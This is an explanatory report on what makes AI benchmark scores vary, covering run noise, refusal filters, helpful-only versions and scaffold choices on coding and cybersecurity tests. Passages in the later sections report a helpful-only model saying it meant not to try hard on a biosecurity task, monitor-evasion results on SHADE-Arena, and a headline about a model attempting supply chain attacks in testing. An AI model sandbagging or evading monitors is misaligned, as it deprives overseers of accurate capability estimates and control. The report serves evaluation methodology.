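Even with every setting fixed, a second run of a benchmark rarely gives the same score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They tested three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, 60,000 attempts in total.

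The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Those ranges overstate the usual difference between two runs because they compare the best of ten runs with the worst. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies an average difference of about 1.7 points between two runs. A developer who runs two equally good systems once each would see a gap of 3 points or more about 16% of the time.

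Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. The model should then always pick the most likely next token, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice. In one example, two attempts by Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens before their wording diverged. One then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. A temperature of 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who chose it for consistency would have understated the model's ability.

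Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. For a true difference of δ points and a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs for each system is about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 1.5 points, testers need 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

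Small tests need more runs, because a score's standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. With a similar mix of difficulties, a 40-task cybersecurity test would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 18 runs of each system. Scores vary less for systems that solve nearly every task. A system that scores 95% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point, so the strongest current models are probably more consistent on SWE-bench Verified than the three in this study.

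Developers can also score repeated attempts more strictly with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k requires only one of the k attempts to succeed. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the pass^k estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 15.5% at pass^5, 34.4% at pass@1 and 52.9% at pass@5, so its best case (pass@5) was 37.4 points above its worst case (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but in their detailed results that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 had in R2E-Gym at a temperature of 0.

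Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, which requires all five to succeed, can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 30% on both. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores about 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. The first model is the better choice for a company that wants to hand over work without checking it, and the second is more useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

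### The sizes side by side

| What changes | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 |
| Strict resource limits to three times the recommended amount | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 2, within the noise |
| Strict resource limits to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 |
| Nothing: highest and lowest of ten identical runs | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| 10 to 50 million tokens | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | about 8, in the share of tasks solved at all |
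| 1 to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath | 12 |
| One long attempt to ten short ones, same total tokens | five benchmarks | 3 to 28 |
| Pass@1 to pass@5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 24.9 |
| Pass^5 to pass@5 | SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym |

These differences do not simply add up. More memory does not help an agent that runs out of tokens first, and extra attempts raise the score little when the first already solves most tasks. Two developers who matched every setting in the table would still get different scores from identical runs, and they could reduce this variation only by averaging more runs.

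## Refusals, safety filters and helpful-only models

Two testers who use the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts can still get different scores if one tests a version of the model that refuses some of the work. A refusal scores zero, like a failed attempt, because it contains nothing the grader can mark as correct. On a test with four options per question, a model that knew every answer but refused to give any would score 0%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. In an agent test, a single refusal can end an attempt after hours of successful work.

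Some refusals are hard to notice. The model may give a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out part of what the question asked for, and the grader may mark it as incomplete. A safety filter may also pass the request to a weaker model, whose work counts towards the first model's score.

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may reflect the model's safeguards rather than its ability. A government can still learn something from that score about what the public can do with the product. But the score is poor evidence of what people could do if they stole the model or got past its safeguards, or if the developer later relaxed a filter.

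### What testers can switch off

Training a model to refuse changes its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so the refusals remain when the developer switches off the safety filters. A helpful-only model is meant to lack both the trained refusals and the filters that the released product has.

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI, SecureBio had access with the biological content filters disabled. The model still refused often enough to limit SecureBio's analysis of ABLE, one of its agent tests. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio judged the model's performance on ABLE to be on par with leading models already on the market.

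### The same weights with and without filters

The clearest measurements come from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights and differ only in Fable 5's extra filters. When a filter triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually takes over. The table lists the benchmarks on which Anthropic published scores for both models in June, plus one benchmark for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

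| Benchmark | Mythos, without the extra filters | Fable, with them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (5.1 models) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, both models ran in mini-SWE-agent at high effort, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. A filter triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts (about 93 of 445), and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts.

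The loss of 3.7 points is larger than expected from this substitution alone. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so using it for a fifth of the attempts should lower the score by about 1.1 points if those attempts were typical. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or it may have done worse when continuing work that another model had begun. The rest of the loss could also be due to chance. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.3 points, so the full 3.7-point loss is only 1.6 times the standard error.

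The gap between the 5.1 models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about twice its standard error and in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters that triggered on unrelated tasks. In June, Anthropic had acknowledged putting broad coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. According to paddo, users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside benchmarking firm showed that the weights had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

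A few percentage points can matter when readers compare companies. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on the same infrastructure, and it scored 83%. Mythos 5 scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.5, but Fable 5, the version that the public can use, scored only 1.3 points higher.

Outside testers can get a third result from the same model. Anthropic's API blocks flagged requests by default, and testers have to opt in to the fallback. If a block had ended the attempt, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below Opus 4.8's score. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran Fable 5 with the fallback on. Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the company's index of several benchmarks.

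The filters make far more difference on cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures, on a 16-step scale, how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, completed an average of 10.75 steps, and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. On another test, attacking a web browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

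Anthropic concluded from the filters' consistency that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. If that conclusion is right, the filters lower the browser score by about 80 points, nearly twice the largest scaffold effect in the experiments described earlier. A reader who saw only the product's score would greatly underestimate how dangerous the weights are.

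### Refusals on FrontierBench

Filters can also distort comparisons on tests with no apparent connection to weapons or hacking. FrontierBench v0.1, a successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1 from the same team, has 74 tasks that are harder and cover more science and engineering, such as computational biology and physics simulation. In July, Anthropic ran several models on it in mini-SWE-agent and counted how often filters intervened.

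| Model | Reasoning effort | Score | Model calls flagged | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | xhigh | 44.4% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | max | 33.7% | 42% | 26% |

Opus 4.8 took over in the flagged attempts, so it did much of the work in a quarter of Fable 5's attempts. On its own, Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%, about half of Fable 5's score.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose that the flagged attempts were of average difficulty and succeeded at Opus 4.8's usual rate. Fable 5 must then have succeeded in about 39% of the other attempts:

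(33.7 − 0.26 × 18.7) / 0.74 ≈ 39.0.

At that rate it would be slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol instead of 3.8 points behind, though still well behind Opus 5.

The flagged attempts probably differed from the rest, however. If 42% of all calls fell within 26% of the attempts, those attempts must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the others. They may have involved harder tasks, or Opus 4.8 may have taken more steps to do the same work. The correction could therefore be too large or too small. A Mythos 5 run on the same tasks would give a better answer, but Anthropic did not report one.

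The two Anthropic models probably differ so much because they have different filters. Fable 5 has additional biology filters that restrict advanced research, while Opus 5 has the same biological protections as Opus 4.8. Opus 5's cybersecurity filters also allow users to search source code for flaws. Some of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 may therefore come from Anthropic's choice of what to block.

### Correcting a score for refusals

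If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, testers can calculate three scores:

- *a*, if refusals count as failures
- *a* + *r*, if refusals count as successes
- *a* / (1 − *r*), if the tester leaves the refused questions out.

If a model refuses some questions, the score it would get by answering everything lies between its score with refusals counted as wrong and its score with refusals counted as correct. Excluding the refused questions gives a good estimate only if they are about as hard as the others. That is doubtful on a dangerous-capability test, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may also be the most difficult.

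Fable 5's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how much the choice can matter. The estimates below assume that Fable 5's unflagged attempts succeeded 88% of the time, which was Mythos 5's overall rate.

| Treatment of the flagged attempts | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 70% |
| Opus 4.8 finishes them | 84.3% (measured) |
| Leave out | about 88% |
| Count as successes | about 91% |

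The same model in the same scaffold could score from 70% to 91%, depending on how the tester treats a fifth of the attempts.

OpenAI reports two scores for one of its biology tests, which covers troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. One is the ordinary score, and the other counts all refusals and safe completions as successes. The second is the cautious choice for a safety decision. If a model scores below a danger threshold even when every refusal counts as correct, refusals cannot be the reason it looks safe.

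OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 falls below the experts' 80% on that test "when we exclude refusals", which could mean counting refusals as successes or leaving them out. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, just above the experts. Its true score could be below 80% if that figure counts refusals as successes, or well above 80% if it counts them as failures.

This method is informative only when refusals are rare. The highest and lowest possible scores are 5 points apart with 5% refusals and 50 points apart with 50%. The method works even less well for agents, because when a model refuses the third step of a long task, counting the task as a success also assumes that the model could have completed every later step. A high refusal rate on an agent test like ABLE therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty that recalculating the score cannot remove.

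Testers can also have another model answer the refused questions, as OpenAI did when it used Opus 5 to fill in for Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark. The combined score fairly represents a product that has such a fallback, but it underestimates the first model's ability whenever the substitute is weaker.

### Which versions developers tested

The most reliable way to correct for refusals is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Developers increasingly do this for hazardous biology, but the version they use varies from test to test, even within one system card.

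| Tests | Model version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.5 (April) | versions that sometimes refused, scored in two ways |
| US government biology tests, GPT-5.5 (April) | one version representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals |
| Anthropic's expert trials and tests on known biological weapons, Mythos 5 (June) | earlier helpful-only version |
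| Anthropic's automated tests of biological design, Mythos 5 (June) | final model |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 (July) | highest score from several snapshots, including a helpful-only version |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the second set of tests in the table. It found that GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals showed no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security compared with the helpful-only version of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. The helpful-only version is the right baseline here. If CAISI had compared it with the ordinary GPT-5.5, the newer model's stronger refusals could have hidden an increase in ability.

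Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for the design tests because models seldom refuse those tasks. An advantage is that the scores describe the model it released. For Opus 5, Anthropic took the highest score on each test to estimate the upper limit of the model's capability. This biases the scores slightly upward, which is the cautious direction for a safety test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again took several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

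### The proposal to report both scores

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test every advanced model both before and after safeguards. The first result estimates the harm that someone could do with unrestricted access. The second indicates how well the safeguards prevent it. The combination of the two determines what a developer can safely do:

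| Without safeguards | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | may be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | may be safe to offer through a restricted service, if the company protects the weights from theft | needs stronger safeguards before any release |

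A low score with safeguards on could come from either situation in the middle column, although publishing the weights would be safe in one and reckless in the other. Both situations in the bottom row, where Mythos 5 belongs for cybersecurity, would produce a high score with safeguards off. Its ExploitBench result and the count of 407 flagged attempts come close to what Bowen and colleagues ask for, but a flag rate measures how often the filter triggers in ordinary testing and is weaker evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

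When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025, few gave results both with and without safeguards. The main exception was OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which gave detailed results for both versions. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models, but didn't report how often they refused or publish any results with safeguards. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models tested still refused requests. Outside evaluators had mostly tested the public versions, perhaps because companies didn't give them access to any others. CAISI's access to a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5.5 suggests that this has begun to change.

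One objection to full disclosure is that detailed results could help attackers. Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, but would let them tell the public only whether a model crossed a given threshold. They also cite a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, in which companies were asked to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

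### The limits of helpful-only testing

Bowen and colleagues concede that a capable version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, they say, the developer should build a helpful-only version for testing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so, which shows that it is practical for large companies. But this creates another dangerous model that could be stolen, and the company has to guard it at least as closely as the one it releases.

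The helpful-only version may also differ in ability from the released model. If it is an earlier snapshot, it lacks whatever the model learned later, and the training that removes refusals could weaken other skills. Anthropic expected its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, but did not directly compare those capabilities. It compared the two versions' behaviour in about 1,450 simulated investigations each, but only to check for misconduct. Developers could easily test the assumption by running both versions on harmless biology or programming tasks that neither refuses. If the helpful-only version scored 5 points lower, readers would have reason to suspect that its scores on hazardous tasks also understated the released model's ability.

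Helpful-only models may also remain somewhat reluctant to comply. Anthropic used another model, Mythos Preview, to check 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5 for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that Mythos Preview flagged as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it said it intended not to try too hard on the most hazardous part of a biosecurity task. In the ninth, which was harmless, the model declined to cheat on a programming test.

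Eight cases in 1,700 are too few to change an average score much, and Anthropic found no clear sign that the model's work was worse in them. However, the check could have missed any reluctance the model didn't write down. None of the nine cases came from the sample's 500 transcripts of cybersecurity tasks, which supports Anthropic's decision to test the ordinary Mythos 5 on those tasks and only switch off its safeguards.

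A model that doesn't refuse a task may still score below its best. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 attempted the side task almost every time and never refused when it reasoned at length, so refusals did not hold its score down. Yet its success rate was close to zero when the monitor could read its reasoning. A prompt that Anthropic found through an automated search raised the rate to 9.2%. Testing a helpful-only version would not have revealed any of this increase.

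Extra training on similar tasks also raised the SHADE-Arena score, but by less than the prompt did, and it made the model decline the side task more often. Task-specific training can teach a model something new, and then the higher score no longer reflects what the released model can do. Anthropic limited this risk by training on tasks from a different test. Repeating this training for every benchmark takes a lot of work, so it makes most sense when a helpful-only model scores just below a threshold and a modest improvement would change the release decision.

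## Independent tests and the choice between one shared scaffold and each developer's own

An outside tester can remove many of the differences described so far by giving several developers' models the same tasks, limits, number of attempts and marking. It still has to choose a scaffold. Some testers run every model in one shared scaffold, and others run each model in the software its developer recommends. In 2026, researchers tried both approaches on similar cybersecurity tasks.

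### Epoch AI's reruns of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI runs most models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold. According to its documentation page, *SWE-bench Verified*, the model takes one action at a time, sees the output and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It has a command line and two tools for changing files, but no network access. An attempt ends once the model has used 2 million new tokens or reread 20 million from earlier in the conversation. Models reach these limits only when something has gone badly wrong, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

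Epoch AI introduced this set-up on 12 February 2026, when it changed the scaffold, the task environments and the token limits together and retested its key models. It reports that scores improved significantly, but its change log gives no before-and-after figures for individual models. Such figures would show only the combined effect of the three changes. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out the older results, which stops readers from attributing gains from the new set-up to the models themselves.

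A shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others. Epoch AI copied one of its editing tools from Anthropic's format and the other from OpenAI's, because other developers often adopt these formats. A model trained on a different format has to use an unfamiliar tool. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added newer versions of OpenAI's own tools for models released after GPT-5.1 and fixed a bug that had miscounted the reasoning tokens Google's models used. Epoch AI expected neither change to affect existing scores, but a tester who had skipped this work could unknowingly have put one company's models at a disadvantage.

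Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of the 16. The real effect is probably far smaller, since earlier runs in another scaffold had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Developers have also left out tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

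The choice of scaffold matters more. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15%. Two scaffolds picked at random would usually differ by less.

Even the interface through which the scaffold sends requests to the model can affect its score. Most companies accept requests in Chat Completions, a standard format that OpenAI introduced, so a tester can run nearly any model with one piece of software. But the format may not support everything a model can do. For example, it may drop the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so that an agent has to work out its plan again. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer format, and MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on τ-bench from its own interface.

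MiniMax measured this itself and has an interest in persuading customers to use its interface. But if the figure is right, a tester could send identical requests to every model and still underestimate MiniMax's by 23 points. Using identical requests is therefore fair only if they work about equally well for each model.

Open models pose a further problem for outside testers because many companies host them, some unreliably. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. These faults were noticeably worse for GLM-4.6, then a new model, than for the established Qwen3. Hosts are most likely to have faults just after a model's release, when testers are under the most pressure to publish.

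### AISI's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

AISI has tested both companies' models on a common set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives these average success rates at the highest level, "Expert":

| Model | Developer | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
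| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The Decoder reports that the 2.8-point gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. A rough calculation supports this. All four success rates are consistent with 105 attempts per model, possibly five at each of 21 tasks. With 105 attempts each, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points, more than twice the gap. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is about three times its standard error, so the test can distinguish those two models.

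In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a higher figure for the model, which succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. AISI may have changed the tasks since, or the difference may be noise. Either way, Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5 if its April figure is compared with GPT-5.5's later one, but below it in the figures published together.

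On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview at first finished three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished two. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten, and reported GPT-5.5's result as three of ten. If two models both succeed about 45% of the time, their results over ten attempts each will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer version also solved a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved that network before, so this result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. Both versions had the same name, so someone comparing their results could easily think that AISI had changed the test.

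AISI measures time horizons using a simple scaffold and the 2.5-million-token limit, and acknowledges that both understate what models can do. It accepts this partly because, without the limit, recent models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. A basic shared scaffold likewise keeps scores low enough to show differences between models, so it is better suited to tracking progress than to judging whether a model is safe.

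A common set-up also lets AISI compare models from companies that publish very different kinds of results. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardened network mentioned earlier. It is AISI's hardest and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models could do from the intended starting point. The error affects the comparison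 with GPT-5.6 Sol less, as long as that model had the same extra access. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results cannot show whether OpenAI was ahead.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) ran nine models in one scaffold, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) ran seven, each in the scaffold recommended for it. Five models appear in both.

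| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | one for all models; GPT-5.5 also ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI | the one recommended for each model |
| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | two hours |
| Attempts per task | three, counting the best result | one |
| Tasks | 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 898 tasks from flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel |
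| Software's standard defences | on | off in the main test |
| Marking | 16 steps towards a full attack, checked automatically | solved or not, with an AI judge checking which flaw the model used |

In ExploitBench, every model received the same instructions and six tools. Lee and Brumley noticed that some models stopped well before the limit, so they repeated the whole test with prompts to keep going. The scaffold prompted a model to submit what it had if it went 50 turns without submitting anything, and to continue if it stopped early. After three quarters of the turns, the scaffold prompted the model to concentrate on the best result still within reach.

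The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws a model reached the middle of the scale or completed a full attack. At the middle level, the model has partial control of the program but has not escaped its main protective barrier.

| Model | Middle level, no prompts | Middle level, with prompts | Full attack, no prompts | Full attack, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
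| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle level, Gemini is three flaws ahead of GPT-5.5 without the prompts and 14 behind with them. Both comparisons used a shared scaffold and differ only in a few short messages. Some of Gemini's drop came from API failures, which became about three times as common with the prompts and ended attempts early. Lee and Brumley treat the version without prompts as their main result because results with prompts partly measure how well a model follows instructions. But the version without prompts partly measures whether a model keeps working without being told to, which is also different from its ability to attack software.

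GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex CLI, where it reached the middle level on 20 of the 41 flaws, compared with 13 in the shared scaffold, and completed one full attack, compared with none. The average attempt cost $10, compared with $51 in the shared scaffold. Lee and Brumley call the gain from Codex CLI real but small. At the middle level the increase was more than half, although some of it could be chance with only 41 flaws.

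ExploitGym produced a closer contest between the two leading models. The last column divides each model's average number of calls by its average time.

| Model | Scaffold | Reasoning effort | Solved with the intended flaw | Solved with any flaw | Average minutes | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Claude Code | max | 157 | 226 | 102 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | xhigh | 120 | 210 | 70 | 5.4 |
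| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | xhigh | 54 | 65 | 104 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | max | 15 | 36 | 67 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | high | 12 | 18 | 76 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | xhigh | 7 | 9 | 14 | 3.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | auto | 4 | 11 | 118 | 2.1 |

Mythos Preview's lead of 37 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Mythos Preview alone solved 66 tasks, GPT-5.5 alone solved 29, and both solved another 91. The lead is almost four times its standard error. It shrinks to 16 tasks if a success through any flaw counts. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, by 22 tasks to 12.

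The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looks much larger in ExploitBench's headline results (18 full attacks to none) than in ExploitGym's (157 to 120). The scaffolds probably explain little of this difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the solved ExploitGym tasks with the software's defences switched on, and on V8 the count fell from 38 to 17 for Mythos Preview and from 27 to 3 for GPT-5.5. On V8 with the defences on, Mythos Preview is therefore far ahead in both benchmarks, whether the models share a scaffold or use their developers' own.

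Newer models have since exceeded these scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Gooding gives the same figure in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model scored 39.0% on a new version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The original ExploitBench can't show whether a better scaffold would help a model that already scores 100%.

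### Who ran the models

Neither benchmark was entirely free of the developers' involvement. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the ExploitBench experiments themselves and that Anthropic supplied only credits for using its models. But Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

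The ExploitBench paper reports five attempts at each flaw for the Claude models and three for the others, which fits Anthropic's account because it suggests that someone collected the Claude results separately. Lee and Brumley counted only three of the five Claude attempts. If Anthropic did run its own models, the harm is limited, because the scaffold is public, the scoring is automatic and outsiders could check the transcripts. But readers would have to trust the company about anything the transcripts leave out, such as runs it discarded.

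The ExploitGym team came mostly from universities but included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Wang and colleagues' account is more specific and so more likely to be right. The file could have contained anything from a formatting note to real help with the task, and Mythos Preview's lead is hard to interpret without knowing which.

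The marking also differed. For most models, two AI judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Opus 4.6, decided whether an attack had used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements. For the two models that Anthropic ran, only the Claude judge decided. When the researchers compared both judges with human experts, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58 cases. The Claude judge's only mistakes were accepting two of the 28 attacks that had used a different flaw, an error rate of about 7% on such attacks. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would not count, and its lead would fall from 37 to 32. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the judge's errors seem unlikely to explain the lead.

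### Limits by turns and by time

Lee and Brumley limited turns because they think limits on time or money make scores depend on the provider's server speed and prices as well as the model's ability. They point out that models in ExploitGym varied about eightfold in the number of turns they took under the same two-hour limit.

Most of that variation comes from how long the models ran, since the number of calls per minute varied only 2.6-fold. Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls, 54 per task, because it often classed a flaw as unusable and stopped after an average of 14 minutes. The difference in speed is still enough to affect the comparison between the two leaders. At their average speeds, GPT-5.5 could make about 645 calls in two hours and Mythos Preview about 340, so the time limit probably favoured GPT-5.5, which came second.

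Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past two hours. The researchers didn't run GPT-5.5 for six hours because of the cost, so nobody knows whether its score would have risen as much. On harder targets, two hours would be far too short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five hours, two and a half times ExploitGym's limit.

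The amount of work in a turn also varies. The ExploitBench instructions encourage models to make several tool calls in one turn, so a model that does so can do more with its 300 turns than one that makes a single call each time. The amount of text models wrote per turn also varied about threefold. Lee and Brumley have some evidence that the turn limit didn't hold the weaker models back, since those models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left. But an attacker is more likely to run out of time or money than turns, so a time or cost limit may be more relevant to assessing danger.

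### The case for each design

The main argument for a shared scaffold is that only the model changes. Lee and Brumley write that any differences between models in their main test are attributable to the model. This is true of the test as they ran it, but when the same scaffold added prompts to keep going, GPT-5.5 overtook Gemini at the middle level, so the order there depends on the scaffold as well as the models. A tester who wants to say which model is better in general needs to find the same order in at least two shared scaffolds. Mythos Preview meets this standard in ExploitBench, where it came first at both levels with and without the prompts.

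A shared scaffold may also disadvantage a model whose developer trained it in different software. Opus 4.5, for instance, gained about 20 points on AgencyBench when run in Anthropic's scaffold. A tester who used only a shared scaffold would count the lower score as a weakness of the model, although few customers or attackers would choose to run it that way. Lee and Brumley suggest that an attacker using a public model would use its maker's tools, so they treat the Codex CLI result as a practical upper limit.

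The developer's own scaffold doesn't always show a model at its best, though. Companies design their scaffolds mainly for everyday programming, where it can be sensible for an agent to give up on a task that looks impossible. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 gave up early so often that it solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues had already lowered its reasoning effort from the highest level because it was stopping early. They acknowledge that other instructions, specialised security tools or more attempts might have raised the scores.

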